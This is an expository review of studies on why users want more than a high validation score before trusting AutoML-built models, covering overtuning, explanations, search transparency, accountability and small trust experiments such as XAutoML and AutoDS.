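# Why a high score does not make people trust a machine-learned model, and what further checks they ask for

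## Automated model search and what it means to trust its result

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches for a good machine-learning model for a given dataset. A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer derives from past examples and uses to make predictions. For instance, a computer can use the records of patients who have already been diagnosed to derive a way of predicting the next patient's diagnosis. To build such a model by hand, someone has to repair gaps in the data, choose and combine the columns, pick a type of model and adjust its settings. AutoML software makes most of these decisions by building many versions of the model, scoring each one and returning the version with the best score.

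The chain from data cleaning to final predictor is a pipeline, and each pipeline that the software tries during a search is a candidate. The earliest systems only tuned the settings of a single type of model, while later ones assemble complete pipelines. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) put downloads of AutoML packages at more than 100,000 a month in *Position*, a call for AutoML research to pay more attention to users. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have all developed such software. It appeals to people partly because it saves specialists time and partly because it is meant to let a physician or an engineer with no training in machine learning get a working model from a spreadsheet.

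Such a person, though, receives only one model and one score. Whether that score justifies using the model depends partly on how it was obtained.

### One run, step by step

The Heart Disease dataset from the University of California, Irvine, is a small medical example. It has 13 features (columns such as age or blood pressure) for each of 303 patients, and the task is to predict who has heart disease. In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) gave these data to 30 professional data scientists, half of whom used an AutoML prototype while the other half wrote their own code. The split and the search space described below are illustrative.

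The software first divides the patients. Suppose it sets aside a fifth of them, 61 people, and works with the other 242. It splits the 242 into five parts of about 48, trains each candidate model on four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. It scores models on patients they weren't trained on because a model can do very well on patients it has already seen simply by memorising them. In the AutoDS experiment, seven of the fifteen data scientists who coded by hand made an error, and one of the common errors was to skip the split and report a score from the training data.

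The search space is the set of pipelines and settings that the search may try. For example, three ways of filling in missing values, three ways of rescaling the columns and five types of classifier give 45 pipelines. Each classifier also has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. If each classifier has three hyperparameters with ten values each, there are 45,000 candidates, and a search that tries 200 covers less than half a percent of them.

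The software then trains candidates one after another and ranks them. If it tries the candidates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$, and $s_k(\lambda)$ is the score of candidate $\lambda$ on part $k$, it returns

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_T\}} \; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(\lambda).$$

A physician may care whether the model makes medical sense, or want it to miss fewer sick patients even if it raises more false alarms, but these concerns don't affect which model is chosen unless someone has written them into $s$ or the search space.

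The average in the formula is the validation score, which measures performance on the data the search used to compare candidates. Because the software picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner's validation score tends to overstate its true performance. A search can even end on a candidate with a better validation score but a higher true error than an earlier leader, which is called overtuning. The 61 patients were locked away to provide a separate test score, which stays a fair measure only as long as nobody uses it to choose between candidates. The test score is also coarse, since one more or one fewer correct prediction changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

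### How the software decides what to try

The search procedure is the rule that picks the next candidate. Random search draws candidates from the search space without using earlier scores. Bayesian optimisation, used by the open-source tool auto-sklearn, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising candidate. Genetic programming, used by the tool TPOT, keeps the better pipelines and alters and recombines them to make new ones. Tree search treats a pipeline as a sequence of moves and tries more candidates from branches that have scored well.

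Agents built on language models instead take a user's goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, write and run the code, and revise it based on the results. The search space is whatever code the language model can produce, so it is harder to say afterwards what the search covered. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 such systems and found that over 90% had no explicit mechanisms for trust and safety, a category that covers fairness, explainability and auditability.

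Whatever the search procedure, the candidates it ranks often have nearly the same score. Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) note in *XAutoML* that AutoML systems tend to produce very different candidates whose performance does not differ significantly. The software still has to rank one first, so a user who looks further down the list may find a model that scores about as well but works quite differently.

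### The physician who picks the second-best model

The same paper, which presents XAutoML, a tool for looking inside AutoML results, illustrates that situation with a scenario. Alice is a physician with no knowledge of machine learning. She wants to predict who is at high risk of cardiovascular disease, so she uploads records of her past patients to a web service, which returns a model with a validation accuracy of 87%.

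Because a misclassification could do serious harm, Alice does not want to use the model blindly. She sees that the other models on the list have similar scores, and she checks how many patients the top model misclassifies. Then she looks at which features matter most to each candidate, and at a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one. Most candidates rely most on the shape of an electromyography trace, which agrees with her expectations. (Electromyography records skeletal muscle, so this is presumably a mistake for electrocardiography.) The top candidate's second most important feature is the patient's sex. Alice disagrees with that and turns to the runner-up, which uses chest pain during exercise instead. She goes through several patients about whom this model is uncertain, finds that they have no clear symptoms, and chooses the model.

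Zöller and colleagues invented Alice to illustrate what their tool is for, so her story is not evidence of what physicians do. The feature she objects to may be medically sound, since standard calculators of cardiovascular risk take sex into account. She also never tests either model on patients from outside her own records. She ends up more comfortable, but the reader can't tell whether she ends up with the better model.

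Real users sometimes choose a model other than the highest-scoring one. In the AutoDS experiment, seven of the fifteen people with the AutoML prototype submitted a model that scored below the best one available. Wang and colleagues explain that some had already spent time inspecting and adjusting an earlier pipeline and stayed with it, which is a more mundane reason than Alice's.

### The claim and the studies behind it

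Alice behaves as Zöller and colleagues believe users generally do. Summing up earlier research, they write that participants refused to use a model made by AutoML "just because it performed well", by which they mean that good performance alone was not enough reason to use it. They attribute this finding to all four studies they cite.

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to showing that people refuse a model despite a high score. Most of its 20 student participants said they would not deploy any of the models they saw in a basic AutoML interface, although that interface already showed much more than a score. The other three studies fit less well. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about explanations in AI products. These people design products for others, and the study is not about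 AutoML. The AutoDS experiment found low confidence in the automatically built models, but all fifteen people who had used the prototype said they wanted to adopt it in their daily work, which is hard to call a refusal. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 217 people who work on machine-learning projects about how much automation they would like. Averaged over the stages of a project, only 14% preferred full automation. However, people who want to stay in control may still use a high-scoring model, and the survey did not ask anyone to accept or reject one.

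So the evidence for the word "refused" is mainly what 20 students said they would do. These papers better support the broader point that people want more than a score.

### Three further grounds for trust

People ask for three kinds of things besides a high score. One is an explanation, which is information about why a model predicts as it does, either for a single case or overall. Alice gets one when she learns that the top candidate model relies on the patient's sex.

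People also ask for evidence that the search was sound. Zöller and colleagues illustrate this with a second imagined user, a consultant called Bob. He finds that his search tried only one pipeline with a support-vector machine (a common type of classifier) and that its candidates are scattered across the search space rather than clustered around a good region. He concludes that the search stopped too early and lets it run longer.

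The last is the ability to change the result, for example by removing a feature and searching again, or by editing one step of the pipeline. The evidence for it in that paper is narrower, because it comes from five of the 36 interviewees, who added it to a prepared list of information needs. Lindauer and colleagues, however, treat customisability as a separate goal from predictive performance and transparency.

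In practice, a system can have one of these without the others. Commercial AutoML products usually show which features matter, but according to Zöller and colleagues they often withhold the search space, the hyperparameters and how the search ran, so customers get an explanation but have little means of judging the search. In other cases, the search is fully logged and has clearly settled on a good region, but it returns a weighted combination of many pipelines that no physician could follow.

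The AutoDS prototype let users change a model but offered little else that people ask for before trusting one. It exported every model as editable code, and seven of the fifteen users edited some of it. Two improved their score, two made it slightly worse and three dropped their changes. The code did not show why the software had chosen a random forest in one case and logistic regression in another, which one user still wanted to know.

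Even a good explanation of the winning model can also fail to reveal a flaw in the search that produced it. In a third scenario in the XAutoML paper, a researcher named Charlie has built a system that performs fairly well, though worse than its rivals. He discovers that its Bayesian optimiser had too few tries per pipeline, so it had in effect been sampling at random.

### Who is asking

Alice, Bob and Charlie stand for the three groups of users that recur in this literature. Domain experts know the field of application, such as medicine, but not necessarily machine learning. Data scientists build models for a living. AutoML researchers develop the search software.

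According to Lindauer and colleagues, domain experts mostly want to understand the final model or, better still, what it reveals about their subject. Data scientists like to automate the repetitive parts of the process while keeping control of it, and want to know why the software returned one model rather than another. AutoML researchers want to see how the search behaves. A demand for "transparency" can therefore mean quite different things depending on who makes it.

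The groups overlap. Zöller and colleagues report that many of their interviewees found it hard to place themselves in just one. They suggest describing people instead by three kinds of knowledge (of the domain, of machine learning and of AutoML), which a person can have in any combination.

### Three meanings of trust

In these studies, "trust" means at least three things. Stated trust is how confident people say they are in a model, usually on a rating scale. Willingness to deploy is whether they say they would put the model into real use. Warranted trust is trust that matches the model's reliability in its intended use, and a questionnaire can't measure it without a separate check on the model.

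Stated trust and willingness to deploy usually go together, but loosely. Drozdal and colleagues asked about both and found a correlation of 0.67, so each explains less than half of the variation in the other. People may also be rating their trust in the tool rather than in the model it produces. One participant remarked that they could still trust a tool that produced a model too inaccurate to deploy.

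The gap between stated and warranted trust is wider. In a trial of XAutoML, for instance, users rated their trust higher once they had the tool, although it drew on the same data as the plain display they had seen before. The increase may have been justified, but we can't tell from the ratings.

In the AutoDS experiment, the group with the better models was less confident in them. Wang and colleagues measured quality by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Models from the AutoML group averaged 0.919, and those from the eight hand-coders who made no errors averaged 0.899. When asked how confident they would be in deploying their model, the AutoML users averaged 2.4 out of 5 and the hand-coders 3.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hand-coders may have felt surer of their models because they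 had written the code themselves. These results don't settle whether a hospital should use any of the models. Medicine is a high-risk domain, where a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone, and a good score on a benchmark of 303 patients is weak evidence that a model will work for another clinic's patients.

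## Interviews and surveys of people who use automated model search

In *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their own jobs. The data scientists in the AutoDS experiment, by contrast, had never used AutoML before, and nobody needed the models they built. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between October 2019 and March 2020. The interviewees had an average of five years' experience with machine learning, and all but two had formal training in it. They worked on problems as different as credit scoring and brain scans.

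The participants gave AutoML an average of 4.1 out of 5 for improving efficiency (the time it takes to develop a model) and 3.88 for improving effectiveness (how well the final model performs). The difference is only three or four points in total across 16 people, so the ranking of the two means little. Participants said that gains in accuracy were often small, and they did not consider a more accurate model alone a compelling reason to adopt AutoML. They were discussing whether to adopt a tool, so this doesn't mean that they rejected particular models with higher scores.

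Speed impressed users more. One data scientist at a travel company had looked at 50 models in the time that colleagues working by hand needed for two or three. Users rated transparency lowest, especially those using cloud services, who gave their tools an average of 2.2 out of 5 for it.

Six of the 16 participants said they went back to building models by hand for mission-critical projects, because they had to justify their choice of design and how the model reached its decisions, and AutoML did not let them do that. Xin and colleagues also sorted participants by how they described using AutoML. Three of the six who went back to manual work had used it only for prototypes. The other three were among the six participants who had used it in production, where a model drives decisions with real consequences. Of the three production users who did not report going back, two worked on fraud detection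 and one on supply chains, though one of the fraud specialists preferred manual work wherever speed was unimportant.

### The other samples

Wang, Weisz and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM and showed them a demonstration of an AutoML tool. One said, "AutoAI is the future. I hate it, but it is the future." Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 analysts and managers, mostly in companies, about how they used or planned to use AutoML. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users in mid-2022, focusing on how they worked around the tools' shortcomings.

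In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) used 20 interviews and an online survey to study why practitioners choose different methods of setting hyperparameters, from tuning by hand to Bayesian optimisation. The survey of preferred automation levels in the previous section also belongs with these studies.

| Study | Who took part | Experience with automated search |
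|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | 16 interviewees | All had used AutoML professionally |
| Wang and colleagues, IBM interviews | 20 interviewees | 5 had tried it, once or twice |
| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 29 interviewees | 8 active users, 10 experimenting, 11 neither using it nor planning to |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 interviewees | All had used AutoML at work |
| Hasebrook and colleagues | 20 interviewees, 71 survey respondents | Most respondents had used at least three tuning methods |
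| Wang and colleagues, automation survey | 217 employees of one IT company | Most did their work without automation at the time |

Interviews like these can show that a reason exists and how it affects someone's work, but not how common it is, so "six of 16" should not be read as 38% of AutoML users. Nine of the 16 participants in the study by Xin and colleagues were personal connections, and ten of the 19 in the study by Sun and colleagues were recruited by word of mouth. Both studies included only people who had used AutoML, so they miss anyone who considered such a tool but decided not to use it.

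Studies that include non-users have the opposite problem. In Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviews, a retail manager compared building models without understanding them to "giving a loaded gun to a child", and an analyst at a travel company expected people to make "horrific mistakes" without noticing. Both were in the group that neither used AutoML nor planned to.

Nearly all of this evidence describes software from between 2019 and about 2023. The tools have changed since then, so a complaint about a missing chart or metric may no longer apply. The question of who is responsible for an error depends much less on the software version.

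### Who answers for a mistake

A data scientist at a travel company told Sun and colleagues that AutoML could handle simple, repetitive work but that important decisions still needed people, because "these tools cannot take responsibility". An engineer at a social network similarly said that if a medical model failed in one percent of cases, there would be no way to hold it accountable.

Neither of them worked in medicine. Sun and colleagues write that participants in healthcare tended to avoid AutoML, but the one they quote on this gave mostly practical reasons. He said traditional methods were more stable and easier to use, and might give better results, because experienced people knew how to prepare health data. The study lists three participants under healthcare, but all three used AutoML in some form, one of them for the language processing in a chatbot.

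One researcher in the study by Xin and colleagues, who trained models to recognise brand logos, gave their tool full marks for transparency because it logged everything and let them inspect the design of every neural network it tried. They still had no idea what the networks were doing. Good performance on one run was not enough for them to take responsibility for a model. Without hands-on experience, they said, you could not "put your signature on the models" and send them into production.

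Some of the literature treats this motive as established. In a review of earlier work, Hasebrook and colleagues write that practitioners refuse automatically built models, even good ones, to avoid being accountable for something they don't understand. They cite the experiment by Drozdal and colleagues, whose participants were students. The interviews are better evidence because the interviewees have jobs where a bad model could cause trouble. But only a handful of them gave this reason, and some were talking about fields other than their own.

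### Explaining the model to someone else

Other people turn down a model because a client or colleague would not accept it. One of the IBM data scientists worked as a consultant on projects that typically lasted six or 12 weeks. This consultant often got much better performance from random forests, which combine many decision trees, than from logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight that a client can read. But clients struggled with complex models, so when data and time were short, the consultant could end up choosing the one that was easier to understand. The consultant was describing complex models in general, including those built by hand, but AutoML makes the problem worse if it ranks candidates on accuracy alone.

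Another IBM data scientist said that in healthcare, the team typically implements a model from a published paper, even if its own model is better, because hospitals prefer the published one. Wang and colleagues explain that published models have been through peer review and validation by experts in the field. It is reasonable for hospitals to want that review and validation, and a score on one hospital's data doesn't replace them.

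Physicians who do research have similar wishes. Ooms and Spruit (2020), in *Self-Service Data Science in Healthcare with Automated Machine Learning*, collected requirements from such physicians and counted how often each came up. Knowing how a prediction works, so as to trust it more easily, came up five times, as did being able to use machine learning without writing code. Using logistic regression to follow medical research guidelines came up four times. The four open-source AutoML tools they compared met none of the requirements about explanation.

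Participants also told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that they worried about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they understood to require explanations of automated decisions. Large financial decisions caused concern inside firms even without a law. AutoML can also help with compliance. The data scientist at the travel company in the study by Xin and colleagues was enthusiastic about a tool that automatically wrote the legal compliance documentation.

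An explanation designed for clients may win their confidence without giving them any means of finding faults in the model. Six of the 19 people Sun and colleagues interviewed made their own charts, often because the tool's charts were unsuitable for outsiders. A software engineer at an insurance company called the tool's charts "ugly, not informative, and not easy to understand". Another participant left technical detail out of his explanations because it confused clients, and added that this also stopped others from copying the idea.

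A better score can also be persuasive. A biomedical researcher told Xin and colleagues that the hardest part of using AutoML was getting collaborators to trust it. To win their trust, the researcher also built the standard models and showed that the AutoML model performed better.

### Scores that did not hold up

A data scientist at a small healthcare company used a cloud service to build a model that identifies objects in videos. The service reported 94% accuracy and 94% precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are correct). When the company tried the model outside the service, both figures were far lower. Staff spent a couple of hours trying to see how the model worked and found it extremely hard to use. The data scientist, who had thought highly of the tool beforehand, then gave up AutoML altogether and went back to manual development.

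Xin and colleagues don't establish what went wrong. The reported score may have been too high, the new data may have differed from the old, or a data preparation step may have been lost when the model was moved out of the service. Whatever the cause, this refusal has a firmer basis than most of the others, because someone checked the model despite its good score and the check failed.

Other participants check models before anything has gone wrong. Five of the people Xin and colleagues interviewed built models by hand to compare with the automatic ones. For credit scores, the engineer at the insurance company described running the old, well-trained model and the AutoML model on the same batch of cases and comparing the results. A large difference means there may be a problem.

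This routine takes little effort and should catch gross errors. However, it measures agreement with the old model, and a new model that corrects the old one's mistakes will also disagree with it. To tell whether a disagreement is an error or a correction, the company would have to find out which borrowers repaid.

Some faults don't show up in the score the tool displays. A healthcare data scientist told Sun and colleagues about a platform that reported only precision for classification. A model can have excellent precision and still miss most of the people who are ill, as long as the few it flags really are ill. The travel company's data scientist was worried about target leakage, where a feature gives away the answer the model is supposed to predict. This participant said the tool detected a leak only if a feature matched the answer almost perfectly, so they had to arrange the data themselves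 to prevent subtler leaks. A search that ranks candidates by score will tend to favour pipelines that exploit a leak.

### Understanding that comes from doing the work

Automatic tuning methods such as Bayesian optimisation usually find good hyperparameters in fewer tries than grid search, which tests every combination on a preset list. Yet more of the people Hasebrook and colleagues surveyed had tuned by hand than had used any automatic method.

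More than 97% of the 71 respondents had tuned hyperparameters to improve performance, but 77% had also wanted to save computation, 76% to save themselves effort, and 69% to understand the model better. Hasebrook and colleagues use "understanding" to mean being able to predict how a model's behaviour will change when a setting changes. Interviewees said that manual tuning helps with this because they can guess what a setting does, change it and see at once whether they were right. A program that tries 200 settings overnight may find a better one without the person testing any guesses of their own.

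People also avoided methods they did not understand. Two interviewees had rejected Bayesian optimisation because they were unsure how it worked. Two academics chose grid search because their readers already knew it, whereas they would have had to explain Bayesian optimisation in the paper.

Many of the other reasons were mundane. Some participants used whatever was already installed, and one scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Respondents rated ease of use and the size of the search space as the strongest influences on their choice of method, and social considerations, such as colleagues' opinions, as the weakest. Manual tuning is therefore not always a sign of distrust. Respondents dropped out during the survey, and only 31 finished it.

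Hands-on experience also has a drawback, because someone who trusts only models they have built themselves will keep their modelling habits, including the bad ones. Two academic researchers told Xin and colleagues that they valued AutoML because it was not bound by their habits. One said AutoML had found models they would never have tried by hand, and that these did better than their usual choices.

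One of the IBM data scientists had given AutoML a problem that his team had already solved, and it produced a better score. The team then rewrote its own model along the lines that AutoML recommended. He had no complaint about the model, but he had not used the tool since. During the interview he began to wonder why, and said that perhaps it felt like cheating, or perhaps he feared putting himself out of a job.

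### Prototypes, baselines and people who accept the result

In all the interview studies, people use AutoML for a quick first attempt. Eight of the 16 participants in Xin and colleagues' study had used it for prototypes. A machine-learning engineer at a social network used it to find out what performance to expect on a hard task, then tried to beat that by hand. IBM data scientists also spoke of a baseline they could improve on.

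Engineers who use an automatically built model only as a baseline have reason to care whether its score is right, even if they would never deploy it. If data leakage has inflated the score, they may spend weeks trying to match a result that no model could reach without the leakage, or discard a sound model for falling short of it.

The score is enough for some purposes. One person told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that 80% accuracy could be acceptable in many business uses. The head of technology at a health organisation in Kenya was satisfied with about the same accuracy for a chatbot. The clearest example in these studies is a researcher at a social network who could deploy a new model automatically if its results passed a certain threshold.

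People may deploy a model even when they are uneasy about it. A product manager who worked on fraud in online shopping told Xin and colleagues about putting the best model into use without reading up on how it worked. The manager then found it practically impossible to explain to a business colleague how the system decided on a transaction.

People with less training seem more willing to accept the result, though the interviews offer little evidence of this. Xin and colleagues interviewed only two novices. One, a programme manager in supply chains, liked being able to use machine learning without bringing in teams of consultants, and at first asked for more control over the tool but decided during the interview that they didn't need it. The other was curious about all the models AutoML offered, so spent longer on development with it than without it, and was among the six who went back to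 manual work. An experienced machine-learning engineer said training might make people warier because engineers know how a badly trained model can fail, whereas AutoML is like magic to an outsider.

The automation survey by Wang and colleagues covered more people and found a similar pattern. Domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation than data scientists did. Expert data scientists rated explanations as extremely important at every stage of a project. "Citizen data scientists", who build models without being specialists, had the least need for explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that this group's projects may have lower stakes. If so, their low need for explanations does not necessarily mean that they trust models more.

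The same survey found that people wanted more automation than they had. Most did their work by hand. Averaged over the stages of a project, 42% preferred a system that makes suggestions while a person directs it, and 22% preferred one that takes the lead with some human involvement.

These figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues advertised the survey in May 2020 on the company's data science chat channels, which had roughly 2,000 readers. Of the 217 people who qualified, only 75 answered every question. The survey asked people only about the stages they had worked on. Domain experts had mostly worked on early stages, such as gathering requirements, so the survey provides little evidence of how a physician or an engineer would react to a finished model.

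Professionals tend to see the readiness of novices as a danger. The retail manager who spoke of a loaded gun wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists who had shown they knew what they were doing. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland heard this view repeatedly. It may be well founded, but data scientists also have an interest in keeping the work to themselves. None of these studies compared the quality of the models that novices and professionals used.

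### Code written by language models

Agents built on language models came into use after most of these interviews, and checking their results includes checking their code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts in which scientists each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the tool's output was acceptable. The accounts came from a survey in July and August 2025, most of them from people at US universities. The tasks included data handling and statistical analysis, but the study is not about AutoML.

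The checks were mostly informal. In 52.8% of accounts, people said they ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true figures may be higher, since O'Brien and colleagues counted only checks that people explicitly mentioned.

Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. This fits what the engineer told Xin and colleagues about magic. People's confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

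Running the code is a weak check for model search. It reveals crashes, but code that reports a score from the training data runs without error. Some of the hand-coders in the AutoDS experiment made this mistake.

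## Experiments and ranking tasks on trust in automatically built models

Experimenters can show everyone the same models, vary what people see or do, and check whether their trust changes, whereas interviewers rely on people's accounts of past or imagined choices. Researchers have run only a handful of such experiments on AutoML, each with 10 to 36 people. Two of the teams also asked people to rank kinds of information by how much each matters for trust, and the highest-ranked information was not always what had changed their trust ratings.

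### The same models with one more chart

Drozdal and colleagues suspected that AutoML products leave out information that would make people trust them more. They used interviews to learn what commercial products show and omit, then tested some of the omitted information on 20 students. The students looked at screenshots of a single AutoML run, which had supposedly produced models for approving loans. They rated their trust and said whether they would deploy any of the models.

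With the basic display, 17 of the 20 students would deploy none of the models. With one added chart, showing either the data or how the software had constructed new features, 16 would deploy one, so at least 13 students changed their minds. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

Only the information about the models changed during the experiment. A student who rejected a model after seeing the basic display but accepted it after seeing the chart was accepting the same predictions, including the same mistakes. So the experiment is good evidence that information affects whether people say they would deploy a model, but it doesn't show that the students became better at judging models. Most rejected the models at first and most accepted them at the end, and which judgment was right depends on whether the models were good enough for lending.

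The students may still have had good reasons. A chart of the data can show that a column is mostly empty, and a chart of feature construction can show whether the software has combined columns sensibly. It is reasonable to become more confident after looking for a problem and finding none. But then a chart that reveals a problem should make people less confident, and Drozdal and colleagues could not test this with only one run. A stronger experiment would plant a flaw in one of the models, such as a feature that leaks the answer. If students accepted the flawed model as readily as the sound one, the mere presence of the chart would be reassuring them.

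The set-up was also limited because the students had no loans to approve, so they faced no consequences for turning down a useful model or accepting a bad one. They also answered the same questions about both displays, so students who noticed that one had an extra chart could have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

### Less confidence in the better models

The 30 participants in the AutoDS experiment were professional data scientists who rated models they had built. Wang and colleagues recruited them from a multinational IT company and randomly assigned each one to use the prototype or write code. Participants had an average of 3.5 years' experience and were given up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could. Those writing code received a partly prepared notebook, a document where code can run piece by piece, with five suggested algorithms. The prototype could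 generate up to eight pipelines and showed which features mattered and how many patients each model misclassified.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect model. The tool users' models averaged 0.919, and those of the hand-coders who made no errors averaged 0.899. Out of 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the tool users' models therefore put about two more in the right order.

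That advantage is small and may not carry over to new patients. If the scores came from a held-out fifth of the 303 patients, the standard error of a single AUC would be about 0.04, twice the difference between the groups. All the tool users chose from the same eight pipelines, so their 15 results are not independent measurements of how good automatic models are. One person who coded by hand finished in 17.9 minutes with an AUC of 0.923, higher than the tool users' average.

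The tool's clearer benefit was that none of its users made an error, whereas seven of the hand-coders did.

Even so, the tool users were less confident in their models than the hand-coders were (2.4 out of 5 against 3.3). Wang and colleagues excluded the seven hand-coders who made errors from the AUC comparison, but their confidence statistics only work out if all 30 participants are included. Two of those seven had not split their data, so inflated scores may have made them confident. This could explain only part of the gap. Even if both had given the maximum rating of 5, the other 13 hand-coders would have averaged about 3.0, still well above 2.4.

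Wang and colleagues suggest that the effort the hand-coders put into their code may explain some of the gap. The tool users had also seen several alternatives with similar scores, which may have reminded them that their choice was somewhat arbitrary, while the hand-coders had tried only about three models on average. It is also not entirely clear what the ratings mean. One hand-coder was confident of having "the best model I can get with this dataset in 30 mins". This is a judgement about what the person could achieve in the time limit, and someone could make it about a model that is unfit for use in a hospital.

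A third group, given a finished notebook written by a colleague, could have helped separate these explanations. They would have had readable code without having done the work themselves. Low confidence among these participants would point to authorship, and high confidence would point to something about automation.

The tool users had low confidence in their models, but their trust in AutoML in general rose from 2.7 before the session to 3.5 afterwards.

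### What people did with the models

The seven tool users who did not choose the top-scoring pipeline lost little performance, since the AUCs of all 15 final models had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Participants examined an average of 3.8 of the eight pipelines in detail, so some may not have looked closely at the top-scoring one.

Of the seven people who edited the generated code, only two improved their score. But Wang and colleagues noticed that some participants edited the code to check that the score would change as they expected, even if it went down. One person altered a couple of hyperparameters, saw the expected change and felt they now understood why the software had chosen its settings. These people edited the model to test the software, so a designer who removed the editing function because it rarely improved the score would also remove that test.

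Wang and colleagues also report that tool users who spent longer studying the results and examined more pipelines ended up with better models. The analysis can't establish this relationship, because it uses 11 explanatory variables for only 15 people. With so many variables and so few people, almost any set of results would appear to fit well.

The participants still lacked some information. One said, "I'm not sure about the features it created for me." The feature-construction chart in the loan experiment was meant to provide that information. Wang and colleagues recommend showing how the software makes new features so that people can stop nonsensical ones, such as the absolute value of a patient's gender.

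### An hour of looking inside the search

Zöller and colleagues tested XAutoML, their tool for inspecting candidates and the search that produced them, on 36 people. Participants first saw a notebook with the usual output of an AutoML system: a text description of the best pipeline, its error on the test data and a chart of the error during the search. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Then they used XAutoML to explore the same run, working through at least 16 small tasks, such as finding out why the model classified a case as it did, and rated the five statements again.

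Participants' agreement with "I would trust a model constructed by AutoML" rose from 2.77 to 4.00. Their agreement that they had enough information to decide whether to use the model rose the most, from 2.43 to 4.26. They also felt better informed about how good the model was (3.23 to 4.49), what it did (3.03 to 4.34) and what had happened during the search (2.74 to 3.71).

These are large effects, but the design makes it hard to say what caused them. Everyone saw the plain notebook first and XAutoML second, so we cannot separate the tool's effect from the effect of spending most of an hour on the same problem. The notebook contained very little visualisation, and Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that simpler charts might have produced similar gains. They began recruiting with colleagues and professional contacts, and one of the tool's developers ran each session, so participants may have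 given generous ratings.

Zöller and colleagues counted people as domain experts if they knew the field of application, whatever else they knew. Domain experts' trust rose from 2.74 to 3.89, almost as much as everyone else's, but their understanding of what had happened during the search rose only from 2.84 to 3.37. Those with little knowledge of machine learning often said they lacked the background to follow the search or were not interested in it. The rise in domain experts' trust probably did not come from a better understanding of how the search had worked.

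While using the tool, most domain experts quickly discarded the model AutoML recommended after looking at its performance and a simplified version of it. Afterwards, they said they would trust a model built by AutoML. These responses are compatible if the experts trusted a process that let them reject the first suggestion. Zöller and colleagues conclude that the experts had identified invalid models, but didn't test the discarded models on new data to see whether they were worse.

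Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. Before using XAutoML, people who knew less about machine learning tended to agree more strongly that they understood what the model did, although the correlation was weak (−0.33). When asked to explain, they described the task the model was supposed to perform, and they remained convinced that it would do the job even after the interviewer questioned this. At that stage, a high rating could mean that the person did not realise there was more to understand.

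### Better understanding without a clear rise in trust

An earlier experiment separated understanding from trust more clearly. In *AutoAIViz*, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2020) gave 10 professional data scientists an interactive chart of an AutoML search that drew each pipeline as a line through its steps, settings and results. Participants had about 15 minutes to answer factual questions using the chart.

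Participants' rating of how well they understood AutoML rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .11). A study of 10 people is too small to show that the chart had no effect on trust. If the true increase was as large as the one observed, an experiment would need about 27 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Weidele and colleagues suggest that 15 minutes with unfamiliar data was too short for trust to grow.

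Participants also picked the pipeline they thought was best. The display listed each pipeline's AUC, prediction speed and group disparity, a measure of bias between groups of people. Four participants chose the pipeline with the highest AUC. Five chose one that was slightly less accurate but about twice as fast, with roughly half the disparity. The last chose a pipeline with no disparity and an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than random guessing.

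The five who gave up a little accuracy wanted good performance on more than one measure, and the display let them choose a model that offered it. They were not refusing an automatic model or asking for an explanation. If the software had combined those measures in its ranking, they might have been happy with the top model.

Four studies have now asked people about their trust at two points, each on a five-point scale:

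| Study | People | What happened between the two ratings | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdal and colleagues | 20 students | One chart added to the display | 3.2 to 4.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 data scientists | Used the AutoDS prototype | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Weidele and colleagues | 10 data scientists | Explored a chart of the search | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Zöller and colleagues | 36 people with mixed backgrounds | Explored the run with XAutoML | 2.77 to 4.00 |

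The questions differed between studies, so the sizes of the increases are not strictly comparable. Trust rose by 0.8 points in the AutoDS group even though participants had no plainer version of the tool to compare it with. Some of the increase in the other studies may also come from growing familiar with AutoML or wanting to please the researcher. In the loan experiment, familiarity is a less likely explanation, since a single extra chart adds little experience, but wanting to please the researcher is a more likely one.

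### What people rank as important

Drozdal et al. and Zöller et al. also ran card-sorting tasks. Each card named a piece of information or a function, and participants ranked the cards by their importance for trust. Performance metrics came first in both studies.

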